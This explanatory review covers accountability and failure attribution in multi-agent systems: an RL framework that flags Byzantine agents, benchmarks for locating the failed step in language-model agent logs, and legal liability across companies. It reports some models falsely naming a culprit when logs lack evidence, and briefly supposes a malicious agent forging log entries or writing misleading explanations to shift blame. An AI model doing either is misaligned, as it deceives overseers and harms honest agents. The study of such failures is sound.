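*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) presents a framework that monitors a network of agents, raises an alarm when rule-breaking increases, and selects which agents to correct. The tests used two games. In one, agents request shares of a limited resource and break the rules by taking too much. In the other, they pay into a common fund and break the rules by paying too little. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, adjusting their behaviour to earn a higher numerical reward, and were not language models. In some runs, 5% or 10% of them turned Byzantine at step 200 of 2,000.

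The framework assigns responsibility in four steps:

1. It records each agent's actions and messages as events in a log.
2. It links an earlier event to a later one if the earlier one helps to predict the later one, a statistical test known as Granger causality.
3. It finds every chain of links that leads from an agent's actions to the harmful event, and gives a chain of k links a weight of 0.8ᵏ.
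4. It divides each agent's total weight by the total for all agents.

Suppose A has one chain of one link leading to the harmful event, B has one chain of two links, and C has one chain of three. Their weights are 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, so A gets 41% of the responsibility, B 33% and C 26%. If B had two such chains, its weight would be 1.28 and it would overtake A, so an agent can rank high because it has many connections. One agent's requests can also predict another's without causing them, for example when both agents react to the same shortage and one reacts sooner.

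The simulations covered 324 combinations of settings and nine methods, with 30 runs of each, for a total of 87,480 runs. With 10% of the agents Byzantine, the framework's top-ranked choice was right in 97% of the runs that produced a score. This figure covers only the top-ranked agent, whereas a group of 100 contained ten Byzantine agents. The median delay before an alarm was 71 steps, which is hard to judge without the rate of false alarms. The design allows false alarms in up to 5% of steps.

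Reinforcement-learning agents in a simulator are an easy case for tracing harm because their actions are numbers, a fixed threshold defines a violation, and the log records everything important. The experimenter also planted the culprits, and so knows which agents they are. In the resource game, counting each agent's excessive requests might identify the same agents, but Alqithami doesn't compare the framework with such a count. Tracing harm is harder with language-model agents, because the harmful act may be a sentence that is wrong only in context.

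Identifying the agents responsible also had limited benefit. The framework reduced rule-breaking in 96% of the settings, but the median reduction was 11.9%. The table shows the results for the resource game with 50 agents, none of them Byzantine.

| Method | Compromise ratio (how often agents broke the rules) |
|---|---|
| No accountability framework | 75.4% |
| Alarms only | 75.4% |
| Penalties for the agents held responsible | 75.4% |
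| Software patches that restrict those agents | 62.7% |
| Full framework | 62.6% |
| Full framework without attribution | 75.4% |
| Fixed limit on every agent's requests | 0% |

Attribution mattered because the framework used it to choose which agents to patch. Penalties had no effect here, although Alqithami's main theorem is that large enough penalties will keep rule-breaking below a ceiling. The fixed limit, which does not depend on attribution, removed all the violations and gave the highest total reward. Hard limits also worked in Heng's experiment with a shared budget.

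The advantage shrank in larger groups. With 500 agents, the framework reduced rule-breaking by 1.5% without Byzantine agents and by 4.1% with them. An earlier version of the paper, *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, reported that interventions prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90% of the configurations tested, which sounds much stronger than a median reduction of 11.9%. The design includes a tamper-resistant signed log, but the simulations used an ordinary log, so they did not test what happens when a malicious agent forges or deletes entries.

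### Finding the failed step in a log

When a team of language models fails, researchers usually start from the log of the run and ask which agent caused the failure and at which step. Much of this work uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which people marked the agent and step at fault. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original tests with one model found the right agent in only 51% to 54% of cases and the right step in only about 13%.

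Newer methods reconstruct how the wrong result came about. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map which steps used information from which earlier steps. The model then marks suspicious steps and traces each error's source and effects. Finally, it evaluates whether correcting each candidate step would have turned the failure into a success.

In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12, an agent retrieved a correct table. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings but overlooked the film *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. Because step 19 only repeated the earlier mistake, DeFA attributed the error to step 16, as the human annotators had.

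The table compares DeFA with a simple method in which a model reads the whole log at once. Both used the model GLM-5.2.

| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Planted errors | Whole log at once | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Planted errors | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

On Who&When, DeFA beat the seven other methods that Deng and colleagues tested at finding both the agent and the exact step. But when answers within three steps of the right one also counted as correct, DeFA scored 71.7% and the simple method 68.5%. A three-step tolerance is generous, because most runs in Who&When come from a set that averages only about nine steps.

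The planted errors come from a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. *Who&When Pro* (2026) builds it by replaying part of a successful run and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), only the cases in which the error turns success into failure are kept. The culprit is therefore known for certain, whereas the labels in Who&When rest on human judgement. But the simple method scores much higher on planted errors, which suggests that they are easier to find, perhaps because everything before them was part of a successful run.

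*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, November 2026) describes a method that works backwards from the final result, following handoffs, where one agent passes work to another, and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur in the log. The method gives a model the linked steps in detail and the rest in outline. In tests on two benchmarks with two models, it located the exact step more often than any of ten other methods, which did not include DeFA. It beat the best of them by 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens.

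Both methods are useful for debugging, where a wrong guess wastes some of an engineer's time, but they are much less suitable for deciding which agent to punish. DeFA blamed the wrong agent in more than a quarter of the Who&When cases, while a protocol with accountable safety must never accuse an honest agent. The failures in these benchmarks are also mostly ordinary mistakes or planted errors, whereas a malicious agent could write a misleading explanation into the log to shift the blame.

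### What the log leaves out

The log often limits what any method can find. Who&When records what the agents wrote but not the exact instructions and messages that each one received. If an agent gives a wrong figure, for instance, the log may not show whether it misread a correct figure or received a wrong one. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of Who&When cases, developers cannot reliably identify the agent at fault from these logs.

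Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures with complete records. An AI investigator that could search these records identified the responsible agent in 66% of cases and the responsible step in 30%, compared with 54% and 17% when it saw only the outputs. Correcting a suspected step and rerunning the team from there raised accuracy in identifying the step to 33%. These results assume that the investigator knows the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, it used the full records to identify the agent in 59% of cases and the step in 26%.

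Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, a system in which one agent plans and directs the others' work. The method found the decisive step in 52% of failures that began in the last third of a run but only 8% of those that began in the first third, perhaps because a bad plan can look reasonable until later steps fail.

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested which parts of a log matter most for finding the original mistake. In their simulated workflows, one component chooses a label that points to the wrong customer record. Later components follow the label correctly and update that record, and a final check reports the error. With the full log, five models found the original mistake in 34% to 97% of cases.

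Zhu and Pu then kept only general log fields of the kind covered by OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does. The models still detected almost every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time. They nearly always attributed the failure to the step that updated the wrong record, although that step had only followed the label. When the log was complete except for the component's choice of label, no model found the origin of any failure.

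Some logs do not contain enough evidence to identify a culprit. Zhu and Pu built pairs of runs in which different components had caused the failure but the visible records were identical. This resembles the proof that three agents cannot guarantee agreement if one of them lies. The models were instructed to answer that the evidence is insufficient in such cases, which is the only justified answer. The table shows how often they named a culprit instead.

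| Model | Basic instructions | Told to rule out other explanations first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

No model named a culprit when the log was obviously sparse. The false accusations occurred when the log was detailed but lacked the decisive information. The stricter instructions also raised the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer when the culprit could be identified from the log, from 24% to 34%.

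### Failures with more than one culprit

Even a complete record may not be enough to determine who is to blame. Suppose agent A writes a faulty database command, agent C, whose job is to check it, approves it, and the command deletes data. Deng and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success, which here is A's. Chen and colleagues look for the moment when failure became inevitable, and if an agent was assigned to catch the mistake and missed it, they blame that agent, which here is C. Both definitions are valid, since engineers can use the first to prevent such commands and the second to improve the checks.

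Experts disagree in practice too. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists independently marked every harmful step in 289 logs. Their judgements about a step differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one specialist might expect a team to search the web before writing code, while another considers it acceptable to start with the code. The paper argues that benchmarks with a single correct answer count many reasonable answers as errors and so make models look worse than they are. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't make the models' verdicts safer to rely on in a dispute, because naming one step doesn't show that the other steps specialists would name were harmless.

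Several agents may also share the fault. *POIROT* (2026) introduces a benchmark that allows for this, with one team of agents for clinical rehabilitation and another for financial trading. An answer counts as correct only if it identifies exactly the set of faulty agents, so a method that judged each of five agents correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right only 59% of the time.

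### When the agents belong to different companies

The studies of logs assume that one investigator can see the whole record. Srinivasan, a law student, argued in a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that this is often untrue when agents from several companies work together. Suppose company X's agent receives a request and decides at runtime to pass part of it to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's. No human selected that combination, and X may not know that Z's agent took part. Srinivasan writes that such exchanges are typically unlogged and hard to reconstruct, though she gives no figures.

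She considers three legal routes for someone harmed by the combination:

- **Product liability** has rules for components, but they assume that a manufacturer chose fixed parts in advance. It is unclear whether X assembled a product when its agent picked the parts.
- **An employer's liability for an employee** requires somebody who authorised the act. That chain breaks when one company's agent delegates to another's.
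- **Joint liability of several wrongdoers** could apply, but the victim needs evidence of what each agent contributed.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan points out that the law does not settle how to divide liability among the parties involved. She sees a similar problem with the EU AI Act, which divides duties between providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them, because an agent that calls another provider's tool spreads responsibility over several firms, none of which can see the whole chain of decisions. Singapore launched a framework for agentic AI in January 2026, which she describes as the first from any government to address such systems specifically.

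Srinivasan proposes three remedies. The law should require a record at every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which company built it. Each agent should have a verifiable identity that can be traced to its developer. Legislators should decide in advance how companies share liability, for instance by presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise.

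The experiments support much of the first proposal. Chen and colleagues found that hiding the agents' inputs reduced the share of correctly identified steps from 30% to 19%, and a handoff record would preserve those inputs where they cross from one company to another. But Zhu and Pu's results suggest that Srinivasan is too optimistic in describing OpenTelemetry's conventions as essentially the tracing infrastructure that liability analysis would need. Zhu and Pu kept only a conservative selection of general fields, and companies could record more. Still, a law that only required logs in a standard format might produce records that show a failure without showing its cause.

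A report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, helps to explain where such records are realistic. It distinguishes three situations:

- One organisation controls every agent, as in an insurer's internal system for processing claims.
- Several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace.
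- Agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them.

Reid and colleagues argue that an organisation has less control with each step from the first situation to the third. The evidence it can collect should shrink in the same way. An insurer can keep full logs of its own agents. Members of a marketplace can make handoff records a condition of entry. On the open internet, a company may have a record of only its own side of each conversation. Their report deliberately makes no policy recommendations, but it identifies who is able to act on each risk.

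Blanchette is more pessimistic. In a 2026 paper, Blanchette applies Tibebu and Shemtaga's Accountability Incompleteness Theorem to legal proceedings about criminal risk assessment, algorithmic discrimination and AI-assisted medical decisions. Blanchette argues that courts in these areas repeatedly had to decide without being able to establish what caused what, and that better documentation or transparency would not have helped. Blanchette proposes withholding authority from a system wherever nobody can trace responsibility for its decisions.

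The theorem does not support this argument, because its proof depends on a false claim about what agents can foresee. Zhu and Pu's experiments are also evidence against it, at least for simple failures. Adding one decision to the log made an otherwise untraceable failure traceable. Courts also routinely decide cases without certainty about causes, using rules about which side has to prove its claim and how convincing the proof must be.

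### What each approach needs from a record

Protocols, log analysis and liability rules need different records because they answer different questions.

| | Signed messages | Full traces | A named responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record needed | Contradictory signed messages | What each agent received, decided and produced | Who built or operated the system |
| What it establishes | Which keys broke the protocol | Where the error probably began | Who has to answer for the harm |
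| Can it single out an agent that did nothing wrong? | Not if signatures are secure | Yes, often | It need not single out any agent |
| Does it cover honest misjudgements? | No | Sometimes | Yes, if the rule does not require fault |

Suppose the four agents looking after the server belong to four companies, and A, B and D approve a change that deletes customer data. Their signatures prove that they approved it, but approving a request breaks no protocol rule. Full traces might show that D summarised the request wrongly and that A and B relied on the summary. All the companies would have to cooperate to provide those traces, including D's, which has a reason to withhold them. A rule that makes the server's operator liable to the customers works without any traces, although the operator may have done nothing wrong.

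These approaches can also support one another. Srinivasan's presumption would make the coordinating agent's developer pay unless it could show that another company was mainly responsible. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to demand signed handoff records before its agent delegated any work, so that the other companies could not later deny what their agents had sent or received. It would also have a reason to search the records for somebody else to blame. Some current models will name a culprit even when the log doesn't contain enough evidence to identify one, so a court would need to see the records themselves and not just a model's verdict on them.
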